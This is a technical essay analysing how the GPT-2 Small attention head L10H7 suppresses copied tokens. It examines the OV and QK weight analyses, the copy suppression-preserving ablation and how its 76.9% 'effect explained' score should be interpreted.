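Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found what they call copy suppression in a much simpler model. They trained networks with a single attention layer and no feed-forward blocks to sort lists of numbers from 0 to 50. Their standard model has two heads and sorts lists of ten numbers. At each step, the model attends most to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one, and copies that number to the output. The vocabulary has only 52 tokens, so a researcher can look at the entire OV table.

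The outcome depended on the training lists. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were about 4.7 apart on average, the two heads divided the range of numbers between them. When Urdshals and Urdshals removed lists with large gaps until the average gap was about 2.2, one head copied every number and the other had a negative diagonal across the whole OV table. Both heads had similar QK circuits, so the second lowered the logits of the same numbers that the first promoted.

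This looks like L10H7, but Urdshals and Urdshals point out a difference in how the heads are arranged. L10H7 comes after many of the heads whose predictions it suppresses. In the sorting model, both heads are in the same layer, so the suppressing head can't use the copying head's output. Where it attends has to depend on the current number and its position. Because there are no earlier layers, it can't meet the condition that earlier layers already predict the token.

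The heads also affect the model's confidence differently. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the suppressing head's output with its average, accuracy did not change, but the loss rose slightly and the output probabilities became more evenly spread. The head therefore makes the model slightly more confident. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 does the opposite in GPT-2 Small, spreading the probabilities out and reducing overconfidence. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that such heads may calibrate copying in either direction, reducing confidence in a model that is often wrong and increasing it in one that is nearly always right. That is plausible, but they tested it on one small network.

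Their account of how the head forms has little to do with correcting errors. Among lists with similar average gaps, very regular gaps left one head almost switched off, more varied gaps produced copy suppression, and still more variation led the heads to divide the range. They think one head is nearly enough for the simpler lists. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, then shrinks the other head until it is too weak to handle any part of the range alone. The weakened head can still reduce the loss a little by adjusting the copying head's output, and this adjustment appears as a negative diagonal.

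## Stating one general description and checking it against the weights

Neither narrow label covers everything L10H7 does, but ruling them out leaves open what the head does on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues turned the prediction hypothesis into a full description, which they call copy suppression. It has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
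3. The head writes a vector that lowers the token's logit.

In "All's fair in love and", the token is " love", and lowering its logit leaves " war" as the top prediction. In a blog post about the project, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing write that without the head, the model completes the phrase with a second "love".

The paper's other examples work the same way. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the earlier layers predict another "Adobe", but the next word is "passwords". In the Beijing text, the word after "A university in" is "Northeastern". In both, as in the cocaine text, the head lowers a wrong prediction and the loss falls. However, the three steps don't require the prediction to be wrong. On IOI prompts, the prediction the head lowers is usually the right answer. One description can therefore cover both the harm the head does on the narrow tasks and the help it gives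 elsewhere.

The description gives all four parts of a label, including the range of text, which is GPT-2's whole training distribution, but it leaves out the size of the effect. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain precisely when copy suppression is active or how strong it is in different contexts. If " love" has a probability of 0.1 before layer 10, the three steps imply that its logit will fall, but not whether by 0.1 or by 3.

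The paper's abstract leaves out the second step, attention to the earlier occurrence. It defines copy suppression as a later head suppressing a token that earlier layers predict and that appears earlier in the text. A head could meet this definition without attending to the earlier occurrence, for instance by attending to its own position and writing the reverse of whatever the state there predicts. Its output on "All's fair in love and" might look much the same. But it would also suppress predicted tokens that appear nowhere in the text, which L10H7 should not do if it has to find an earlier occurrence first.

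### What the head writes

A head's weights are the same whatever text the model reads, so testing them does not depend on the choice of prompts. The test can also cover all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, whereas the copying check in the IOI study covered only names. The QK circuit can be used to test the second step, and the OV circuit the third. The first step happens outside L10H7, so the head's weights provide no evidence about it. Testing it requires running the model to measure how often earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text.

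For the third step, McDougall and colleagues computed the matrix

W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E)

This is the plain OV table, W_U W_OV W_E, except that MLP0, the model's first feed-forward block, transforms each token's starting vector before it reaches L10H7. A diagonal entry is still the head's effect on a token's own logit when the head attends only to that token.

McDougall and colleagues call the output of the first feed-forward block the effective embedding, because later layers seem to identify a token by this output rather than by its starting vector. To test this, they subtracted the starting vectors from the residual stream just after that block on 3,000 OpenWebText documents. The average loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model did no worse without them.

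Other researchers have made the same substitution. Ferrando and colleagues describe its use for successor heads, which make "Tuesday" a more likely prediction after attending to "Monday". *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) uses the block's output in an OV analysis because it "gives better results". Better results alone are a weak reason, since a researcher could pick whichever input makes a head look tidiest. The loss measurement is better support because it does not involve L10H7's weights.

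If L10H7 suppresses what it attends to, the diagonal entries should be among the most negative in their columns. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was one of the ten most negative, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. For 98.86%, it was in the bottom 5%, a much looser threshold that covers about 2,500 tokens of the vocabulary.

Layer normalisation doesn't affect the ranking of entries within a column, because its scale factor multiplies the whole column by the same positive number. But ranks don't measure size, so a diagonal entry could be the most negative in its column and still be too small to affect the output.

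*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports the opposite pattern, a diagonal with large positive entries, in a small transformer that finds the largest token in its input by attending to larger tokens and copying them. To detect copying heads with less computation, Elhage and colleagues proposed checking the signs of the matrix's eigenvalues. McDougall and colleagues mention in their post that they kept finding heads with mostly negative eigenvalues in Llama models. The signs can help find candidates, but unlike the diagonal, they don't show which tokens are exceptions.

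The matrix assumes a very simple source state, so McDougall and colleagues repeated the ranking on real text. They ran the model on a sample of OpenWebText and kept every pair of source and destination tokens where L10H7's attention exceeded 10%. For each pair, they measured how the logits changed because of the information the head moved from that source alone. The source token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of pairs.

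This is close to 84.70%, which suggests that the simple source state is a fair guide to what the head writes. However, the matrix counts each token once, whether it is "of" or a rare word fragment, while the sample counts a token every time the head attends to it. Some of the gap of about six points may therefore come from which tokens the head attends to rather than from the simplification. The sample also includes only cases where the head already attends to the source, so it provides no evidence about why the head attends there.

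### Where the head attends

For the second step, McDougall and colleagues computed

W_U W_QK MLP0(W_E)

Each row stands for a token the model might be predicting at the destination, and each column for a token that might be at the source. The query is a single unembedding vector, so the row for " love" corresponds to a model that predicts " love" and nothing else. If the head does copy suppression, the largest score in that row should be in the column for " love", which is the diagonal entry. The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens.

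This result might arise merely because L10H7 matches similar vectors. GPT-2 Small has tied embeddings, so the vector that predicts "love" is closely related to the one that represents it. If L10H7 worked this way, it would attend to earlier copies of the current token, whatever the model was predicting. At the second "and" in "salt and pepper and", for example, it would attend to the first.

To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced the unembedding vector in the query with the current token's effective embedding. The diagonal's median rank fell from 1 to 78, but it should have stayed at 1 if the head matched identical tokens. They also ran the test on L3H0, a duplicate token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token.

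| Query | Key | Median rank of the diagonal, L10H7 | Median rank of the diagonal, L3H0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unembedding vector (a predicted token) | effective embedding | 1 | 1,910 |
| effective embedding (the current token) | effective embedding | 78 | 2 |
| unembedding vector (a predicted token) | starting vector | 166 | 3,491 |

The two heads have opposite patterns, which is good evidence that L10H7 matches predictions and L3H0 matches tokens. The separation is incomplete, since 78 out of 50,257 is still a high rank, so L10H7 must also respond somewhat to repeats of the current token. Copying heads do much worse on the test. The best median rank for the name movers, over every combination of query and key McDougall and colleagues tried, was 561.

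The last row of the table also shows that the result depends heavily on the effective embedding. When the key is the plain starting vector instead, L10H7's median rank is 166. A researcher who had tried only the plain vector might have rejected a description that the effective embedding supports.

### Function words and related forms

The weights also show exceptions that change the description. The tokens L10H7 suppresses least include " of", " that", " their", " the", " in", " to" and " a". These are function words, which carry grammar more than content.

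These words make up a small part of the vocabulary, so they hardly affect the 84.70%, but they are very common in running text. Suppose a sentence begins "The cat sat on the mat and looked at". The earlier layers will probably predict " the", which has already occurred. Taken literally, the three steps imply that L10H7 will attend to that earlier " the" and lower the token's logit. A head that did this would interfere with a prediction, usually a correct one, in a large share of ordinary English sentences. An accurate description has to exclude these words.

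The boundary of the exclusion is less clear. McDougall and colleagues also drew a random sample from the 3,724 tokens that they count as not suppressed, about 7.4% of the vocabulary (a share that matches neither of their two thresholds). The sample includes " Before" but also " utterly", " enhance", " obtaining" and " unnamed". They note that many are connectives and that nouns are rare. "Function words" therefore summarizes the clearest exceptions well, but it can't be used as a rule to sort the whole vocabulary.

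The list of least suppressed tokens also contains the marker that separates documents in GPT-2's training data. This may help explain where the attention goes when there is nothing to suppress, which the prediction hypothesis leaves open. If the marker is at the start of the text, the head could attend to it while suppressing little. This is a guess that the OV matrix alone can't confirm.

The second revision broadens the description to cover related forms of a word. In 42% of the pairs of source and destination tokens, the source token was among the ten most suppressed but another token was suppressed more. If the 42% and the 78.24% are shares of the same set of pairs, the source token was the most suppressed in only about 36% of them.

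McDougall and colleagues found the pattern by looking at cases where the head's behaviour looked like copy suppression but an early version of their ablation test had missed it. The most suppressed token was often another form of the source token. They wrote rules for five kinds of relation: capitalisation, a space before the word, plurals, a shared root (as in "drive" and "driver"), and different ways of splitting a word into tokens. The rules covered 90% of the 42%.

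For example, one text mentions "America's private prisons" and later "the biggest private". The earlier layers predict " prison", and L10H7 attends to " prisons" and suppresses the singular. In another text, the tokenizer splits the opening word "Berkeley" into pieces, and the head attends to the piece "keley" and suppresses the whole word " Berkeley". A description that required the attended and suppressed tokens to be identical would count both cases as failures.

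Related words have similar unembedding vectors, so suppressing one also lowers the other's logit somewhat. The average cosine similarity between the source token and the related token was 0.520. Suppose the head wrote only a vector −k u_s, where u_s is the source token's unembedding vector, and the two tokens' unembedding vectors had equal length. The related token's logit would then fall by 52% as much as the source token's. In these pairs it fell by more than the source token's. Similarity alone could account for this only if the related token's vector were nearly twice as long, so the head probably also writes something that lowers the related token's logit directly.

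McDougall and colleagues therefore suggest that "semantic copy suppression" is a better description than pure copy suppression. The evidence supports changing the description, but "semantic" is not quite the right word because their rules concern spelling, inflection and tokenisation. A reader could easily take "semantic" to include pairs such as "cocaine" and "drug" or "Beijing" and "China", which none of the rules would link. The researchers wrote the rules after inspecting the cases, and the 90% figure is for those same cases, so a fresh sample would be a fairer test.

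### The inputs behind the matrices

Weights don't depend on a choice of prompts, but multiplying them out requires a choice of inputs. The OV calculation treats the head as attending fully to one token, and the QK calculation treats the model as predicting exactly one token. Both percentages also count every token in the vocabulary equally. Together, these assumptions amount to a very unusual distribution of inputs, in which " the" is as common as a fragment like "eering" and no token has any context.

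McDougall and colleagues measured what the simplification leaves out on the source side. In each of the 5% of OpenWebText completions where L10H7 was most useful, they selected the two tokens that received the most attention, excluding the start-of-text token. They then kept only the part of each token's key that lies along its effective embedding. Attention to these tokens had averaged 0.21, and the median change was a drop of 0.09. The head therefore also uses information about the source tokens that the matrix leaves out.

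A richer input came closer. They ran the model with all attention blocked except to the current token and the start of the text, and used the state just before L10H7 as the key. This state still contains nothing from the surrounding words, but it includes what ten layers add to a token on its own. The median fall was then 0.06. The destination side is a more serious problem, because on real text a single unembedding vector does not account for everything the query contains.

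The 95.72% figure is accurate for W_QK with these inputs, and L3H0, a head with a different function, fails the same test. But the result shows only what the weights can do with a clean prediction, not how much of the head's attention on a web page comes from such a prediction. Attention depends on both the weights and the activations, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which also breaks QK circuits into parts, includes a measure that depends on the activations in a given prompt.

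### Copy suppressor or calibration head

L10H7 also makes the model less confident, which suggests a rival label. McDougall and colleagues calculated the entropy of the model's output, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly, with and without each head's direct contribution. Most heads lower the entropy, as expected in a model that has to pick out a few likely tokens. L10H7 raises it more than any other head. L11H10 and L8H10, which they also class as negative heads, noticeably raise it too.

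McDougall and colleagues found a similar pattern for calibration. A model is well calibrated if predictions it gives a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and overconfident if they are right less often. They compared GPT-2 Small's calibration curve with that of a model that is always certain, on a scale from 0 for perfect calibration to 1 for complete overconfidence. L10H7 reduces overconfidence, whereas most heads increase it. They also say that removing the head's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. But removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident, so they may have reversed the direction by mistake.

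"Calibration head" would therefore be a defensible label, and it is compatible with "copy suppression": it describes the effect on the output as a whole, while "copy suppression" describes the steps that produce that effect. But neither label implies the other. In an invented example, a model gives " love" a probability of 0.6, " war" 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.1. Treating the other tokens as one outcome, the entropy is 0.90. If the head lowers the logit of " love" by 1, the entropy rises to 1.01. If it lowers the logit by 3, the entropy falls to 0.78, because " war" now has a probability of 0.70. Copy suppression reduces confidence only when it is moderate. In the list-sorting model, the head with a negative diagonal made the output slightly more confident.

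The calibration label also supports fewer predictions. A component that shrank all logits by the same factor would reduce overconfidence too, without attending to any earlier word. Someone who knew only that L10H7 was a calibration head could not predict that it would attend to "Adobe" or that it would not suppress " the". Copy suppression is the better label because a single text can provide evidence against it. Calibration is more useful for explaining why a model might benefit from such a head.

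### Why such heads form

McDougall and colleagues claim to explain only what the trained head L10H7 does, which is a separate question from why training produced it. They point out that L10H7 may have started to suppress related forms of a word only after the head formed, in which case that behaviour would not help explain the head's origin. They offer three theories of its origin and call them all speculative.

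The first theory is that the head reduces overconfidence, much like the hedging that Wang and colleagues proposed. *VISIT* (2023) suggests a similar role for a negative name mover head, comparing it to an if statement that reduces "Mary" when it is very strong, perhaps to avoid a high penalty during training. The calibration results fit this theory, but McDougall and colleagues say they also fit the other two. A better test would be to examine the texts on which a newly forming head reduces the loss most, and to check whether the model was nearly certain of the wrong token.

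According to the second theory, the head corrects naive copying. Most words become more likely to occur again once they have appeared, so early heads may learn to copy them indiscriminately, and a later head can then reduce the loss by suppressing the excess copying. In "All's fair in love and", for example, naive copying would wrongly predict "love" again. If the theory is right, negative heads should form at about the same time as copying or soon after.

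The timing in Pythia is roughly as expected. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked name mover heads and copy suppression heads through training in models of several sizes. Name mover heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, and copy suppression heads emerged on the same timescale, though at varying speeds and strengths.

Dahiya and Blondin found that after 2,000 training steps, or about 4 billion tokens, copying the repeated name was already harming Pythia 160M on the IOI task. At that point, the later suppressing head gave the second mention of that name less than 1% of its attention, but a thousand steps later it gave 85%. They found a similar order in the two Stanford versions of GPT-2 Small, where early processing of the repetition mattered before the suppressing head had any real effect.

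Tigges and colleagues treat the Pythia heads as copy suppressors and report that the layers before them already predict both names strongly, which would satisfy the first step of the definition. But they add that the heads lower the prediction of whichever name has occurred more often, which is not part of the definition. Copying develops before suppression during training, but this is weak evidence for this theory over the first, because a model can't be overconfident about copied words before it has learned to copy. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying comes first. They suggest changing the training data, or intervening during training to alter how copying develops, and then measuring the effect on suppression.

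The third theory, that the head partly cancels the tendency of tied embeddings to repeat the current token, doesn't explain the suppressing heads in Pythia. McDougall and colleagues suggest testing it on a model with tied embeddings by checking whether the head attends to the current token in early checkpoints.

All three theories imply that L10H7 should not suppress function words, so this exception doesn't help to choose between them. Function words tend to have short unembedding vectors, so the model may be less confident about them and less likely to repeat them immediately. They also don't become more likely after they have appeared, so there is no naive copying to undo.

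## Testing the description over broad web text

McDougall and colleagues tested how much of L10H7's effect on ordinary web pages follows the three steps of copy suppression. They first took the predictions that L10H7 improves most and checked whether the three steps were present. They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much the model's output changed.

### The choice of text and positions

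The description is meant to cover GPT-2's whole training distribution, so the test text has to resemble GPT-2's training data. OpenAI did not release all of that data, but OpenWebText is an open replication of it. The passages McDougall and colleagues quote from OpenWebText include a salmon recipe and texts about easily guessed passwords and private prisons. Nobody wrote or selected these pages to make L10H7 active, whereas the two narrow tasks always give it something to suppress. An average over OpenWebText depends on its mix of pages, so it may not hold for kinds of text that are rare there.

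L10H7 makes little difference at most positions in a document, and a description of what it does there would be hard to check. McDougall and colleagues therefore mean-ablated the head, recorded how much the loss rose for each next-token prediction, and sampled from the 5% of predictions where it rose most. That 5% accounts for half of the head's loss-reducing effect across the dataset.

Selecting by loss leaves out the cases where L10H7 makes the prediction worse. On most IOI prompts, the head makes the right answer less likely, so removing it reduces the loss, and such a prompt could never enter the sample. The sample can show that the head helps by suppressing copied tokens, but it provides no evidence about what the head does in the cases left out.

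To decide whether a completion was a case of copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues turned the three steps into conditions that a program can check:

1. A token that already appears in the text is among the model's ten strongest predictions just before L10H7, according to the logit lens.
2. That token is one of the two that L10H7 attends to most.
3. That token is among the ten whose logits L10H7 lowers most.

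In the text about Adobe users and easy-to-guess passwords, all three conditions have to hold for " Adobe". They held in 80% of the sampled completions.

The condition on predictions is easy to meet by itself. Common words such as " the" recur constantly, so some word from earlier in the text will often be among the top ten predictions. The condition on logits is much harder to meet by chance, and a single token is unlikely to meet all three conditions that way. But McDougall and colleagues don't report how often the conditions hold for randomly chosen completions or for another head, so it is unclear how far 80% is above the background rate.

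Some of the remaining 20% may also be copy suppression. The conditions apply to exact tokens, so they can miss cases where the model predicts " prison" and the head attends to " prisons".

The test also leaves much of the head's effect unexamined. It covers only 5% of completions, which account for half of the total loss reduction. The other half is spread thinly over the remaining 95%. About 80% of the tested completions passed, so if these carry a proportional share of the effect, they account for about 40% of the total. The test didn't change anything inside the head, so it shows that prediction, attention and suppression occur together, but not that suppressing the attended token causes the change in the model's output.

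### Direct and indirect paths

L10H7 can change the prediction directly or through fourteen later components: the feed-forward blocks of layers 10 and 11, and the twelve heads of layer 11. A more complete test therefore requires specifying which of these effects to measure. McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated different sets of paths and recorded the average loss on OpenWebText. The intact model's loss is about 3.03.

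| Paths from L10H7 replaced with their average | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Indirect paths, except the one through L11H10 | 0.0008 |
| All indirect paths | 0.0016 |
| Direct path | 0.0102 |

A rise of 0.0102 means that the geometric mean probability of the actual next token falls by about 1%. That is a small change for the model, but more than six times the rise from removing all the indirect paths. McDougall and colleagues concluded that an explanation of the direct path would cover the head's main role, so they restricted the next test to that path.

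The first two rows of the table differ only in the path through L11H10, the other negative name mover from the IOI study. Keeping that path intact halves the damage. McDougall and colleagues attribute this to both heads suppressing copied tokens. Normally, L10H7 lowers the prediction of " love" first, which leaves less for L11H10 to suppress. When L11H10 receives only the average of L10H7's output, " love" is still strongly predicted, so L11H10 suppresses it. But L10H7's direct effect is intact in this experiment and also lowers " love", so the model suppresses the same token twice and the loss rises.

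Removing L10H7 from every path at once would understate how much it lowers the loss, because the same mechanism would make L11H10 do some of the missing suppression. Ablating only the direct path avoids this, since L11H10 still receives its usual input and behaves as usual.

This compensation would also help explain why removing both negative heads changed the logit difference on the IOI task far more than removing either one alone.

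The compensation is clear only in the loss. McDougall and colleagues report being surprised that keeping the path to L11H10 made little difference to the KL divergence, and they offer no explanation.

### Deleting everything except copy suppression

To test a description by ablation, a researcher can either delete the described behaviour and see how much of the head's effect disappears, or keep only that behaviour and see how much remains. McDougall and colleagues chose the second and called their method copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA). CSPA would leave the model's predictions unchanged if the description were complete, and would damage them about as much as removing the head if the head did something else entirely.

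The method treats each source token's contribution to the head's output separately. Write r_j for the term from source j:

r_j = a_ij W_OV x_j

For each destination token, CSPA works as follows:

1. Apply the logit lens just before L10H7 to get the model's provisional prediction.
2. Rank the source tokens by their probability in that prediction.
3. Keep the terms from the top 5% of source tokens, and replace every other term with its average.
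4. Reduce each remaining term to its component along the unembedding vector of its own source token, and keep that component only if it is negative.

The third step is the QK part of the ablation and the fourth is the OV part. If û_j is the source token's unembedding vector scaled to length one, the OV part replaces r_j with

min(0, r_j · û_j) û_j

CSPA discards any positive component, because that would be copying. The OV part of CSPA is severe because it keeps only one direction for each source token, while L10H7 can write in 64 dimensions.

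The QK part is more lenient. GPT-2 can read at most 1,024 tokens, so the top 5% still includes about 51 source tokens at the end of a full-length text. CSPA also keeps the intact model's attention weights, so it tests whether the head's effect comes from tokens the model already predicts, but not how the head finds them. McDougall and colleagues note that this filter is weaker than one based on the weights. When they recomputed the attention using only the unembedding directions, much less of the head's effect remained.

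The table uses invented numbers to show how the two parts treat three of the source tokens in "All's fair in love and". Since 5% of a text this short is less than one token, the example keeps only the most strongly predicted token, as the paper's illustration does.

| Source token | Probability before L10H7 | Component along its own unembedding vector | OV part alone | QK part alone | CSPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
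| " fair" | 0.01 | −0.2 | keeps −0.2 | uses the average | uses the average |
| " in" | 0.02 | +0.1 | deletes it | uses the average | uses the average |
| " love" | 0.40 | −2.5 | keeps −2.5 | keeps the whole term | keeps −2.5 |

Under CSPA, the only part of the head's output that still depends on this text is the part that lowers the logit of " love". If the head also directly raised the logit of " war" when attending to " love", the QK part alone would preserve that effect, but CSPA would delete it. The probability of " war" could still rise, because lowering the logit of " love" leaves more probability for every other token.

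McDougall and colleagues ran their experiments in TransformerLens, a software library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom. The library can fold most of layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights, which makes the logit lens simpler to apply.

In their blog post, McDougall and colleagues describe running each of several versions of the procedure on OpenWebText and displaying the results in an interactive app. They looked for apparent cases of copy suppression that the ablation had missed, worked out why, and changed the procedure, until the ablation seemed to capture everything that looked like copy suppression. This is a sensible way to find gaps in a description, and it led them to the suppression of related word forms. It also means that the final score is partly a result of fitting the procedure to this kind of text. The fitting has probably not inflated the score much, because the published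 version has few settings to tune, mainly the 5% threshold and the restriction to negative components. Testing the procedure on documents that played no part in the revisions would show whether it has.

### Calculating the effect explained

To turn the ablation into a score, McDougall and colleagues compared it with a baseline in which they mean-ablated the whole direct effect of L10H7. For both, they calculated the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction and averaged it over OpenWebText. The score is

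effect explained = 1 − (D_CSPA / D_MA)

where D_CSPA is the average divergence under CSPA and D_MA is the average under mean ablation. If CSPA leaves every prediction unchanged, D_CSPA is zero and the score is 100%. If CSPA does as much damage as removing the direct effect, the score is 0%.

KL divergence suits this purpose better than loss. Copy suppression lowers the probability of correct tokens such as "John" as well as incorrect ones such as " love", so a good score should require CSPA to reproduce both the harmful and helpful effects.

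Suppose, for example, that only two continuations of "All's fair in love and" are possible. The probabilities below are invented.

| Model | " love" | " war" | KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| L10H7's direct effect mean-ablated | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.184 |
| CSPA | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.006 |

The two divergences are

D_MA = 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.60) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.40) ≈ 0.184

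D_CSPA = 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.35) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.65) ≈ 0.006

so the effect explained is 1 − 0.006/0.184, or about 97%.

Removing the head's direct effect changes the probability of " love" by 30 percentage points, and under CSPA the probability is 5 points away from its original value. CSPA therefore preserves five-sixths of the shift, or 83%. The score is higher, at 97%, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so an error one-sixth as large produces a divergence about one thirty-sixth as large. For the same reason, a score of 77% on this text would correspond to a probability of about 0.44 for " love", meaning that CSPA preserved only a little over half of the shift.

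The score can also be negative, because a partial description can do worse than no description. If L10H7 normally wrote something that offset part of its own suppression, and CSPA deleted the offset, " love" might fall to 0.05. The divergence would then be 0.324 and the score −76%.

McDougall and colleagues averaged the divergences before dividing, which gives more weight to completions where the head has a larger effect. In an invented example with two completions, mean ablation gives a divergence of 0.200 on the first and CSPA gives 0.020, a score of 90%. On the second, the head does almost nothing, and the divergences are 0.001 and 0.002, a score of −100%. Averaging the two scores would give −5%, as if the description had failed. Averaging the divergences first gives 89%, which is a better summary because CSPA preserves most of the head's effect on the first completion and its error on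 the second is tiny.

### Results

On OpenWebText, CSPA preserved 76.9% of L10H7's effect. Because the OV and QK parts are separate operations, McDougall and colleagues also ran each alone.

| Ablation | Effect explained | Effect lost |
|---|---|---|
| QK part alone | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| OV part alone | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Both parts (CSPA) | 76.9% | 23.1% |

Most of the loss comes from the OV part, so the description is weaker on what L10H7 writes than on which source tokens matter. The separate losses from the two parts add up to 23.7%, close to the 23.1% lost when both apply, so the two parts seem to delete largely different things.

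One likely reason is that the head also suppresses related words. When it attends to " prisons" and lowers " prison", the published procedure keeps only the component along the vector for " prisons" and so loses part of the effect on " prison". The head may also write output unrelated to copy suppression. The overall score can't separate these possibilities. If related words account for most of the loss, the description needs a broader definition of the suppressed token; otherwise, the head does something else as well.

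In the QK test, replacing the terms from 95% of source tokens removes less than 5% of the effect. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most source tokens in a long text receive almost no attention. But the tokens that do matter are nearly always among those the model already predicts most strongly, which counts against the name hypothesis. A head that lowered names whether or not the model expected them would lose much of its effect under this filter, because most names in a document are unlikely to be the next word at any given position. However, the filter is lenient, and many other heads in the last three layers also keep more than half of their effect under the same kinds of ablation.

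McDougall and colleagues next checked whether the description holds where the head matters most. They sorted the completions by how much mean ablation changed the output, divided them into 100 equal groups, and compared the two divergences within each group. In the group with the largest changes, CSPA preserved 88.1% of the effect. The sorting used KL divergence instead of loss, so this group, unlike the sample in the first test, can include completions where L10H7 makes the prediction worse.

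Part of this increase may come from the sorting, because the groups are ordered by D_MA, which is also the denominator of the score. If CSPA left an error of the same size in every group, the score would still be highest in the last group, where that error is divided by the largest number. The result still rules out one serious failure, in which copy suppression accounts for many small effects while something else accounts for the largest ones.

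The description fits L10H7 best on the completions the head changes most, where it scores 88.1%. The overall score of 76.9% is an average of the group scores, weighted by each group's share of the total divergence, so the other 99 groups together must score below that. If the top group accounted for a fifth of the total divergence, for example, the rest would score about 74%.

McDougall and colleagues write in the blog post that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the behaviour of both L10H7 and L11H10, but in the paper they report that figure only for L10H7. They ran CSPA on every head in layers 9 to 11 and found that it preserved more of L10H7's effect than of any other head's, so the score for L11H10 must be lower.

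## What the 76.9% figure shows and does not show

McDougall and colleagues' central claim is that copy suppression makes up "at least 76.9%" of L10H7's role on the training distribution. The figure is a ratio of two average KL divergences, so it does not mean that the head suppresses copies at 77 of every 100 positions. Its size depends on how one measures a change in the output, how one averages over text, and how much of the head the ablation leaves untouched. Most of the evidence for judging it is in the paper's appendices, where some of the scores are much lower.

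### The same ablation scored on loss

McDougall and colleagues also scored CSPA on loss, in two ways. Let L be the intact model's loss on one completion, L_CSPA the loss when only copy suppression remains, and L_MA the loss when mean ablation removes the head's direct effect. The two scores are

net score = 1 − mean(L_CSPA − L) / mean(L_MA − L)

absolute score = 1 − mean|L_CSPA − L| / mean|L_MA − L|

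| Measure | Effect explained, all completions | Effect explained, most affected 1% |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% | 88.1% |
| Net change in loss | 82% | not given |
| Absolute change in loss | 45% | 73.3% |

The net score can be high even when CSPA is wrong on every completion, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In an invented example, removing the head raises the loss by 0.30 on one completion and lowers it by 0.20 on another, while CSPA changes the loss by +0.15 and −0.13. CSPA has lost half of the head's effect on the first completion and 65% on the second, but the net score is 80%, compared with an absolute score of 44%.

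McDougall and colleagues were surprised to find that L10H7 harms almost as many completions as it helps. Heads that are not negative also do frequent harm. Almost all heads in layers 9 to 11 have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions, and L8H10 and L9H5 harm most of them, although both reduce the loss on average. The average benefit of L10H7 is therefore what remains after many gains and losses cancel out. The net score suits claims about how useful the head is, but the absolute score is better for claims about what it does.

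McDougall and colleagues give two reasons for the low absolute score. One is that KL divergence hardly changes when a head alters the logit of a very unlikely token. If the next token has a probability of 0.001 and removing the head raises its logit by 1, the loss falls by about 1.0, but the KL divergence is only 0.0007. For a token with a probability of 0.4, the same logit change gives a KL divergence of 0.12. CSPA keeps the head's output only for source tokens that the model already predicts relatively strongly, so it will often delete an effect on an unlikely token. This error changes the loss a lot but barely affects the KL divergence. As evidence, they report that completions with almost no KL divergence but a sizeable change in loss are more common than the reverse.

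This explains the gap, but lowering a token that the earlier layers do not predict isn't copy suppression as the paper defines it. If L10H7 often does this, the description is incomplete for those completions, even if the overall output changes little.

Their other reason is that the head has little effect on most completions, and CSPA does worst on those. The 73.3% score on the completions with the most extreme changes in loss is consistent with this.

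### How large an error 76.9% allows

There may also be a simpler reason, which the paper does not discuss. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, while loss changes in proportion to it, as in the example with " love" and " war". The calculation below is not from McDougall and colleagues.

Suppose that removing the head's direct effect changes the logit of each token t by δ_t. If P is the intact distribution and Q the altered one, then

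D(P‖Q) = log(Σ_t p_t e^δ_t) − Σ_t p_t δ_t ≈ ½ Var(δ)

where Var(δ) is the variance of the logit changes, weighting each token by its probability in P. Doubling every change multiplies the variance by four.

Now suppose an ablation preserves a fraction f of the head's effect everywhere. The remaining change to each logit is (1 − f)δ_t, and the divergence is (1 − f)² times as large as under mean ablation. The score is therefore

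effect explained ≈ 1 − (1 − f)²

A score of 76.9% requires an f of only about 0.52.

This is compatible with the remark in the same appendix that KL divergence is linear in the log-probabilities after the ablation. The remark is correct if each log-probability can vary freely, but the probabilities must sum to one, so raising some means lowering others. When Q is close to P, the first-order changes cancel in the average, and the squared term is the largest one left.

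The table converts several published scores in this way. The error column gives √(1 − score), the typical size of the remaining error relative to the head's effect.

| Result for L10H7 | Effect explained | Remaining error, relative to the effect | f, if the ablation shrinks the effect evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK part alone | 95.2% | 22% | 0.78 |
| OV part alone | 81.1% | 43% | 0.57 |
| CSPA, all completions | 76.9% | 48% | 0.52 |
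| CSPA, most affected 1% | 88.1% | 34% | 0.66 |

The last column relies on the strong assumption that CSPA reproduces the right changes, reduced by the same factor on every completion. If f varies between 0 and 1 across completions, its average, weighted toward completions where the head has more effect, could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.77. It would reach 0.77 only if CSPA preserved all of the head's effect on some completions and none on others. The error column assumes only that the changes are small.

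The calculation also suggests that the KL and loss results are closer than they look. If CSPA preserved 52% of the effect everywhere, the absolute loss score would also be about 52%, because loss is roughly linear in the effect. The reported score is 45%, so squaring could explain most of the gap between 76.9% and 45% without any special role for unlikely tokens. Taking the square root of each divergence before averaging would test this. If the KL score then fell to around 50%, squaring would be the main cause.

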